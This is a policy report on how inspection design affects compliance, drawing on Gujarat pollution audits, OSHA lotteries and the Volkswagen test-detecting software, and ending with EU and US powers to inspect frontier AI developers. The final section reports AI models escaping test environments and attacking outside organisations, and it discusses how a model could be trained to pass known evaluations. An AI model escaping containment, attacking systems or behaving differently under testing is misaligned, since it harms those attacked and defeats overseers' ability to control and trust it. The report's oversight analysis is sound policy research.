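When the board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest as often as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Since the board kept its severe penalties for extreme violators, most of the extra visits could lead to nothing worse than a letter or a citation. In terms of the deterrence condition, they raised the probability of detection at plants where the penalty was close to zero.

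Suppose five plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and only they would clean up after a visit. Twenty random visits will reach one of them on average. If inspectors have already visited that plant eight times that year, even this visit will probably add little.

Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of which plants are visited. In the model, the board receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment and then ran simulations, in which inspections the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

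That figure comes from the model, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators. It also applies to a board that used its discretion reasonably well. Another regulator could use the same discretion to spare politically connected companies, and random inspections would then look much better. The researchers concluded that even in Gujarat the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

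### Who pays, who chooses and how often to visit

Whether random selection helps depends a good deal on whose choice it replaces. It helped in the audit experiment because plants could no longer pick lenient auditors. In the inspection experiment, it replaced the board's own choice of which plants to inspect, which the board had used to find dirty plants.

The results also suggest that Gujarat had more to gain from accurate information than from extra visits. Apart from the back-checks, the new audits added no plant visits, but they made the reports much more accurate, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution. When inspections doubled, the extra visits went to plants that the board had mostly been right to leave alone. The two reforms could work well together, because honest audit reports would help the board decide where to send its inspectors.

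A few random inspections are still useful because they show how common violations are at plants that the regulator would otherwise ignore. The researchers could not have judged the board's choices without random inspections.

It seems important that a plant can neither change its auditor's pay nor switch auditors, but the experiment doesn't show that the money must come from the government. Research funds covered the pay during the experiment, and when Gujarat later adopted the reform, it made the plants pay a fixed fee.

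### How far the results reach

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than ones chosen and paid by the companies they check. The blogger argued that the old system was so bad that almost anything would have been better, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works. It was easy to guess the direction of the result but not its size, and companies around the world normally choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The blogger also accepted that the experiment gave the reform the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

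A more serious limit is that pollution is easy to measure twice. A second team can take another wastewater sample ten days later and compare the numbers. An engineer's judgement that a new flight control system is safe, or an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, is harder to back-check. A second expert could repeat the work, but two honest experts might disagree, so tying pay to the result would be difficult.

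The weak effect of doubling inspections may be due as much to the board's penalties as to the visits themselves. The board mainly used letters, citations, closure notices and disconnection, and it kept the last two for the worst cases. If fines had risen steadily with pollution, moderately dirty plants would have had a reason to respond to honest audits, and perhaps also to extra inspections.

Gujarat also had more audit capacity than the new system needed, with 42 firms working at the sample plants in the first year. Random assignment is harder where only a few firms can do the work, which could hamper attempts to stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as in finance. They also note that large firms have more reputation to lose, but think American experience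 shows that this is not enough without oversight.

The audit experiment covered only one state and lasted only two years. The researchers warned that the effect could fade, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits, so changing them required the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, with no discretion for auditors or board officials, and the fee has been fixed in advance. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports an order showing that the board still planned to allot auditors by lottery for 2020–21.

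The board did not keep up the back-checks. 3ie found that in 2019 board officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending teams to measure again. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, as possible reasons. Without back-checks, the board also has no good measure of accuracy on which to base a bonus for auditors.

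This is a large omission, because reading a report cannot reveal a plausible made-up number, just as reading Ranbaxy's files could not reveal forged tests. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove the auditor's main reason to lie, but a plant can still offer a bribe, and an auditor can still save money by not sampling. India's state auditor, the CAG, examined the environmental audits of 26 plants for 2017–19. Its *Performance Audit Report of “Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat”* says that only six assessed the plant's total load of air emissions. This suggests that the board was accepting reports with important parts missing, though it doesn't show that the readings were false.

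Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but neither had adopted one by 2019. Both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had a court order to support such a scheme or an existing body of auditors.

In 2025 the national government issued rules creating a new class of certified environmental auditors to supplement the state boards' work. The rules provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that a designated agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, and quotes experts who say the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. The Gujarat results suggest that it will also depend on whether the agency's monitoring includes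 returning to the plants to measure again.

### Continuous monitoring in Surat

The researchers' later work in Gujarat relied less on visits. In Surat, factories that burn coal and other solid fuels installed devices that send live readings of their particulate emissions to the board. The board then created a market in pollution permits. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) call it the world's first for particulates in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* The board capped total emissions and required each plant in the market to hold enough permits to cover its own. Plants that could cut pollution cheaply did so and sold spare permits to plants where cuts cost more.

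J-PAL says the researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories with monitors to the market. (J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth* gives the sample as 292 plants.) Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than those under the ordinary rules.

The factories had monitors whether or not they joined the market, so the trial measures the effect of the market, not of the monitors. Under the ordinary rules, a plant slightly over the limit could expect a mild response, and one under it gained nothing by cutting further. In the market, every extra kilogram used up permits that the plant could have sold. The market depended on live readings, because the board could not have worked out each plant's total emissions from three audits a year.

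Compliance was also much higher. Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, and ThePrint puts compliance among the other plants at 66%. But the two figures measure different things, because a plant in the market complied if it held enough permits, even if its emissions were above the old limit, while the others had to stay below that limit.

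Monitors can fail by accident or because an operator lets them. Readings in Surat regularly went missing, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board then decided to record a high pollution value whenever a monitor sent no reading. Think Global Health quotes Michael Greenstone, one of the researchers, on what followed: "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working." As with the American rule on drug factories that refuse inspectors, the board could penalise a factory for missing readings without proving that the factory was hiding anything.

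Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 solid-fuel plants in Surat would bring benefits worth at least 25 times its costs, mostly because cleaner air prevents deaths. Gujarat has since begun a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) cautions that many state boards may be too weak to copy the model. Live data can replace some visits, but a board still needs staff to check that the monitors are accurate and to penalise plants that emit more than their permits cover.

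## What measured comparisons show about the design of inspections

The board in Gujarat let researchers assign inspections at random, which regulators rarely do. But some regulators choose sites by lottery because they have too few inspectors to visit them all, and others follow a fixed rule, such as publicising every fine above a certain amount. Researchers can use these lotteries and rules to isolate the effect of one feature of inspection. Most of the studies concern workplaces, hospitals and air pollution, where harm is common enough to count.

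### Whether a visit makes a workplace safer

Before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate the effect of inspections, because inspectors often visit after an accident, when a workplace's record would probably have improved anyway. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign that they reduced employment or put firms out of business. The true fall in injuries could plausibly be anything from 2% to 18%.

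The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often order employers to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries that it only revealed. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

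The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers had no list of the workplaces that were in the lottery but not selected, so they picked comparison firms by industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence moderate, although the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates, and if a local office could not inspect its whole list, software chose a random part of it to inspect. OSHA's records include the workplaces that were not chosen, so they can be compared with those that were. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used about 16,000 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

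The size of the federal effect depends on the analysis, so it confirms the California result less neatly than it first appears. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance showed a fall of only 4% per inspection. A result that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

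Much of the gap probably arises because OSHA later inspected some of the lottery losers. By the fourth year after the lottery year, the agency had inspected 78% of the winners and 28% of the losers, according to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. So the lottery changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about half of cases. The raw difference in injuries between winners and losers was 3%, which would imply an effect of about 6% per inspection. The published estimate also covers an extra year.

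Two other studies of the same programme disagree about whether it worked. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main list. In the year after an inspection, the rate of injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer was 20% lower. They found no effect in later years or on other injury rates. The government's evaluation, which Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evaluation of OSHA’s SST Program*, found no significant effect in a trial with 2,520 workplaces or in a cutoff comparison with 7,045. The trial had too little statistical power to detect an effect of realistic size. Li and Singleton also found no significant effect when they limited their data to the one year that an earlier report on the evaluation had used, so the evaluation's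 null result may partly reflect a small sample.

An inspection probably cuts injuries by between a few per cent and 10%. Even the low end looks worthwhile. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $54,000. By Arnold Ventures' figures, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, a benefit of about $43,000, and cost OSHA about $3,400. Employers' spending on safety would reduce the net benefit.

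These studies also miss part of what inspectors achieve. Employers at the uninspected workplaces knew that an inspector might come, and some may have been more careful as a result. The comparison therefore measures only what a visit adds at the place visited, not how much worse all the workplaces would have been without inspectors.

### Choosing which workplaces to visit

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, so which workplaces they choose could matter as much as how well they inspect them. Under the lottery programme, OSHA drew up its lists from a single year's injury rate, and that year was already out of date. The 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006. A workplace could be listed because of one unlucky year and be fairly safe by the time an inspector arrived.

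Johnson and colleagues trained computer models to target inspections better, using several years of injury records and data on industry, size and previous inspections. One model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most. Sending them where the models predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers put the gain at up to 16,000 injuries averted and nearly $1 billion over ten years.

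The benefits were similar when the researchers trained the models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the next four years, so the result did not depend on hindsight. But the researchers calculated the gain from past lotteries, and employers might behave differently if OSHA adopted the method. Employers report their own injury figures, so sending inspectors to places with many reported injuries would give them a reason to report fewer. OSHA audits some of the records, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

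In Gujarat, the pollution board chose plants to inspect better than a lottery did, and in the OSHA study, using a model to choose workplaces worked better than OSHA's own rule. Both results favour targeting inspections over spreading them evenly. But the researchers needed OSHA's lottery to estimate which workplaces respond to an inspection.

### Conduct that changes when somebody is watching

An unannounced visit stops an operator from preparing in advance, but staff know that inspectors are there once they arrive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. To measure the effect of inspectors' presence, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals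 in the three weeks before and after. The study covered about 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, and the patients in the two groups were similar.

Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points. When the researchers randomly reassigned the inspection dates 1,000 times, the fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the random ones.

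It is unclear what the staff did differently. *Under Scrutiny*, an article by Miller from Harvard Medical School, reports that infections and most other things inspectors check did not improve. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were simply more alert. The overall effect is only just statistically significant. If it is real, inspectors see a hospital at its best even when they arrive unannounced, and the improvement fades soon after they leave.

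A public timetable causes a different problem. American counties must keep particulate pollution below a national limit, but filters and laboratory work are expensive, so many monitoring sites take a sample only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to examine pollution on the other five days.

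Near 1,193 sites that monitored the air one day in six, particulate pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was over 7% when the county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. The gap also disappeared when the EPA's network retired a site, although the six-day calendar continued, and it did not appear at sites that sampled every day. These checks make an innocent explanation unlikely, because almost nothing else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle.

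Zou could not observe who cut the pollution. Local governments probably played a part, because a county fails the test as a whole and its factories would find it hard to coordinate on their own. These governments were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were on. The satellite is also an indirect measure, because it covers the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, while a monitor samples air near the ground for 24 hours.

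More frequent sampling seems to narrow the gap in pollution between sampled and unsampled days. At sites that sampled every three days, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. According to a 1993 EPA estimate, a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every six days and $41,000 with daily sampling. Choosing the days at random and keeping them secret might achieve much of the same effect for less, though Zou did not test that.

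Local agencies also run many of the monitors, so they can turn one off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The pollution board in Surat assumed the worst about missing readings, which removes the reason to switch a monitor off.

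### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test, so the company did not need to know the test date in advance. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the EPA sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the software detected this test from signs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. If the pattern matched, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

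The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to find out how clean diesel cars were in ordinary driving. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on public roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens, which had both met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, exceeded it by between 5 and 35 times on the road. The third car, from another maker, was generally at or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads for the Volkswagens' results.

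Outsiders using portable equipment on three cars found the excess pollution, but their measurements did not show its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found little improvement, and kept asking questions. The company admitted what it had done only after the EPA and California used their power to refuse a licence, making clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

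On-road testing, Zou's satellite data and the back-checks in Gujarat each measured what the official system measured, but at a time or place the operator had not prepared for.

### Who does the inspecting

A regulator with two inspectors can send them together to one site or separately to two. Ordinary records can't show which is better, because regulators send larger teams where they expect more trouble. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2016) avoids this problem by studying oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where inspectors fly out by helicopter and the weather affects how many go. The weather has nothing to do with how well a company maintains its platform, so it varies team size almost at random.

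An extra inspector led to more severe sanctions as well as more recorded violations. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), also found that inspectors who knew a company better punished it less severely. A colleague's presence may make it harder for inspectors to be lenient with a company they know. But the researchers found only weak evidence that more severe sanctions prevented oil spills and other incidents, so the case for larger teams is incomplete. Bad flying weather might also change the inspection, for instance by shortening it, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute the effects of that change to team size.

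Training and experience are harder to study because inspectors don't receive them at random. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers around the world by private auditors who check factories for large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male or had visited the supplier before, or when the supplier paid for the audit.

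These findings are correlations. Brands may send their best auditors to the factories that worry them most, and a supplier that pays for its own audit may differ from one whose customer pays. The outcome is also a count of recorded violations, and no second team checked how many each auditor missed. The result on payment is still believable, because the Gujarat experiment found the same thing using random assignment. The result on repeat visits also fits the evidence from Florida's restaurants and medical device factories. The finding about all-male teams has no such support, and a regulator should be slow to base a policy on it.

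### What the regulator publishes

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release for any workplace fine of at least $40,000 and sending it to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the larger fine brought publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how other workplaces reacted to the publicity.

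After OSHA issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied much better with the safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The figure is a ratio of two estimates, so an error in either could change it a lot. But the direction of the effect fits what Shimshack and Ward found about water pollution fines: one inspection can influence many operators if they hear about it.

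Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their own workers. Publicity might therefore do less where workers have little power or the news doesn't reach them. The American Economic Association's summary of the research notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, though workers now also share bad publicity on social media. Press releases can't replace inspections, since OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds a violation. Johnson also did not test whether publicity makes managers less frank with inspectors. The nuclear industry's peer reviewers give that concern as their reason for keeping reports confidential.

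Where safety records appear also seems to matter. A 2010 law made mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already look up the records elsewhere. In a working paper that became *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with mines that the law did not affect. The requirement reduced citations and injuries, apparently because investors noticed the records. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the working paper's estimates as 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries, from the reports of 151 owners. The requirement also lowered labour productivity, which suggests that the owners paid for real safety improvements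 and did not only change their paperwork.

The law's timing makes the study less convincing. Congress passed it three months after the explosion at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by Massey, which was listed on the stock market. Other listed mine owners may have improved safety even without the new rule, because they had seen what the disaster did to Massey. Mine operators also report their own injuries, and Upper Big Branch had reported far too few.

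### How strong the evidence is

The grades below depend on whether treatment was assigned at random, whether someone other than the operator or inspector measured the outcome, and whether the result holds in more than one industry. The graded evidence includes evidence from Gujarat, foreign drug factories and audit firms.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors that the operator doesn't choose, with fixed pay and back-checks | Strong | Random assignment and independent measurements, but no separate test of each part |
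| Checks at times the operator can't predict | Strong | Zou's satellite data and the experiment with hake sellers agree, though the size of the effect varies |
| Inspection visits in general | Fairly strong | Two lotteries point the same way, but estimates range from nothing to 20% |
| Publicity about violations | Moderate | A clear cutoff, but the effect may depend on workers and local news |
| Better choice of sites | Moderate | Good data from lotteries, but the gain is a calculation |
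| Access to an auditor's files | Moderate | Many countries, but the clearest results measure money and market share |
| Inspectors new to the site | Moderate | Similar results in several industries, mostly without random assignment |
| Unannounced visits to drug factories | Moderate | Investigators caught forgery in progress, but the first trial had no comparison group |
| Larger teams | Limited | More severe sanctions, with only weak evidence of fewer incidents |
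| Training and make-up of the team | Weak | Correlations, with no check on what auditors missed |

A strong grade means that the feature probably works, but not necessarily that its effect is large. The six-day monitoring schedule changed pollution by less than 2% on average, while the new audit system in Gujarat cut false reports by about 80%. A regulator with limited money should also consider cost. A press release is almost free, and the only drawbacks of rotating inspectors may be some travel expenses and some loss of local knowledge, so both could be worth trying on moderate evidence.

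Almost all of this evidence concerns frequent harms, such as workplace injuries and air pollution. Researchers choose these because they can count thousands of cases, which they can't do for reactor meltdowns. Suppose 100 plants each have a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any given year, and a better inspection system halves the risk at 50 of them. To have a good chance of confirming the difference, a researcher would need to wait for about 46 disasters at the other 50 plants, which would take roughly 900 years.

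Inspections that reduce small harms do not necessarily reduce large ones. The two were partly linked at Upper Big Branch, which had a high injury rate and many violations before it exploded. But Davis-Besse had only green ratings while acid was eating through its reactor lid, and American airlines had an excellent safety record when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. An inspector who gets an employer to put guards on its machines will prevent injuries without learning anything about a hidden design fault. The study of oil platforms is the only one here that tested for an effect on something like a major accident, and it found little.

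Regulators can test whether their inspectors would notice the warning signs of a disaster before one happens. They can send a second team to the same site without showing it the first team's report, or plant a known fault and see who finds it. Both methods measure the detection rate, which a regulator can improve within a few years, though they don't show how many disasters inspection prevents.

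## Frontier AI developers: what regulators may demand to see

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could also cause disasters too rare for researchers to count. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires them to get a licence before training or releasing a model. The EU can demand to see almost everything about a model once it has a reason to look, while the US government relies mainly on what developers agree to show it.

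Several incidents in 2026 made the question more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model also entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Outsiders learned of these incidents largely from the developers.

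### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. A developer that knows it is developing one of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer then assesses the model's risks, takes steps to reduce them and decides for itself when to release the model. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

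These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

The Commission has three main powers, which it can use in sequence. Under *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. In each request, the Commission must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

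Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or have independent experts do so. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground is broad, so the office could test models fairly often. But it does not have to test any model on a fixed schedule, whereas every American reactor gets a minimum programme of inspections however good its record.

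Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and end the case.

### Access up to the level of an employee

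The Act itself mentions access to a model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that ordinary software uses to send a model questions, and through other means, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. Its second article lets the Commission ask for:

- the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves
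- the source code and the computers that run the model
- the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it is answering
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The Commission cannot demand all of this automatically, because the request has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. But the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, which prevents a developer from granting access so slow that inspectors finish only a few tests.

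Different kinds of access reveal different faults. Inspectors with only API access see the answers a customer would see, after the developer's filters have removed some of them. With the weights, they can run the model without those filters, or retrain it slightly to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show. They can also check that they have the same model the developer's staff use. Otherwise a developer could give them a safer version, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only in official tests.

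The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what inspectors do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer with a record of the inspectors' questions could learn which dangers they test for and train its next model to give acceptable answers to those questions without making it safer.

A request for access must set a deadline, so the developer still gets some notice. Notice probably helps a developer less than it helps a drug factory, since nobody can train a new frontier model in a few days. But a developer could tighten its filters or correct its records in that time.

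These powers concern the model and the developer's documents. The larger gap is that none of the three articles gives the Commission a right to enter an office unannounced, watch people work or question them. If managers ignored an engineer's warning, the Commission would probably find out only from a document or from the engineer. The AI Office has therefore set up a confidential tool for people who work with developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Ranbaxy case showed that such reports can be valuable, but miners at Upper Big Branch also had a confidential hotline and were afraid to use it.

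The implementing regulation addresses two problems that weakened inspection elsewhere. The developer cannot withhold trade secrets from inspectors, but the regulation protects those secrets by restricting what inspectors may pass on. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must check their security and consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one, so it has less influence over the experts than the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

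*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so regulators may struggle to find enough of them. The Commission can appoint evaluators from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 outside specialists, most of whom work in universities (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). A panel of that size is useful, but its members have other jobs, and each knows only part of the field.

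### The price of refusing

*Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine for refusing access at 3% of a developer's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading information and ignoring an order to fix a problem. Christoph instead puts the maximum for refusing access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

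For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 1% ceiling is €200 million and a 3% ceiling is €600 million. The lower ceiling would also give a developer hiding a serious violation a reason to refuse access, since it could risk a 1% fine instead of admitting inspectors and risking 3%. Equal ceilings remove that advantage on paper, but refusal might still bring a smaller fine in practice because the Commission must take account of how serious each breach is and how long it lasted.

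A developer that refuses the European Commission faces only a fine unless the Commission also acts against its model, whereas a drug factory that refuses American inspectors can lose access to the entire American market.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing a licence. The main difference is that the Commission has to justify stopping the model, whereas under a licensing system the developer would have to justify releasing it.

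### How the EU has used its powers so far

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and the Commission may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training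 data. Far more of the early requests therefore seem to have concerned copyright and transparency than dangerous models.

The first real test is the response to the summer's AI agent escapes. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both developers in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

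The Commission has also had trouble getting access to a model. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A foreign government may block European inspectors' access to a company, as China did when it kept American inspectors away from audit files, whether or not the company is willing to cooperate.

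The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it depends less on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help with models it can obtain but would not solve the export problem.

Estimates of the AI Office's size vary. In June 2026, the Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, an official put the total at 145, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. By October, The New Indian Express put the total at about 125.

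As a rough comparison, American audit inspectors sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, which amounts to at least 270 person-weeks. If inspecting an AI developer takes as much work as inspecting one of those firms, 38 specialists working 45 weeks a year could cover about 12 developers, provided they did nothing else. That could be enough for the handful of companies at the frontier, but the same staff also write guidance, answer complaints and read reports, and a developer may release several models a year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

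The Commission already plans to place more trust in developers that sign its voluntary code of practice, Christoph writes, while others can expect more requests for information. Most large developers have signed, though Meta has not. Trusting signatories more saves effort, but signing is weak evidence of safety. The Davis-Besse reactor received less attention because of its good ratings while its lid corroded.

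Politics may limit enforcement as much as staffing does. When the Commission decided to fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so the Commission may hesitate to impose a large fine even if it finds a clear violation.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

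The models that escaped in the summer were in testing, and the AI Act exempts some research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules don't apply during research, testing or development, and some lawyers agree.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the Act's rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources also argued that an escape could show that the developer had failed to assess risks properly in its internal research.

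Either argument might allow the Commission to punish OpenAI or Anthropic. The first does little for prevention, because it gives inspectors authority only after a model has escaped. The second is more useful because it makes poor containment one of the risks a developer must assess, and inspectors could ask about that at any time. If the courts reject both, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use, and the Commission would have little right to examine it.

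### Voluntary access in the United States

A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models before release, and expressly created no mandatory licence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the models and can report dangers to the developer and to other parts of the government. A developer may lawfully refuse the test or release the model despite a reported danger.

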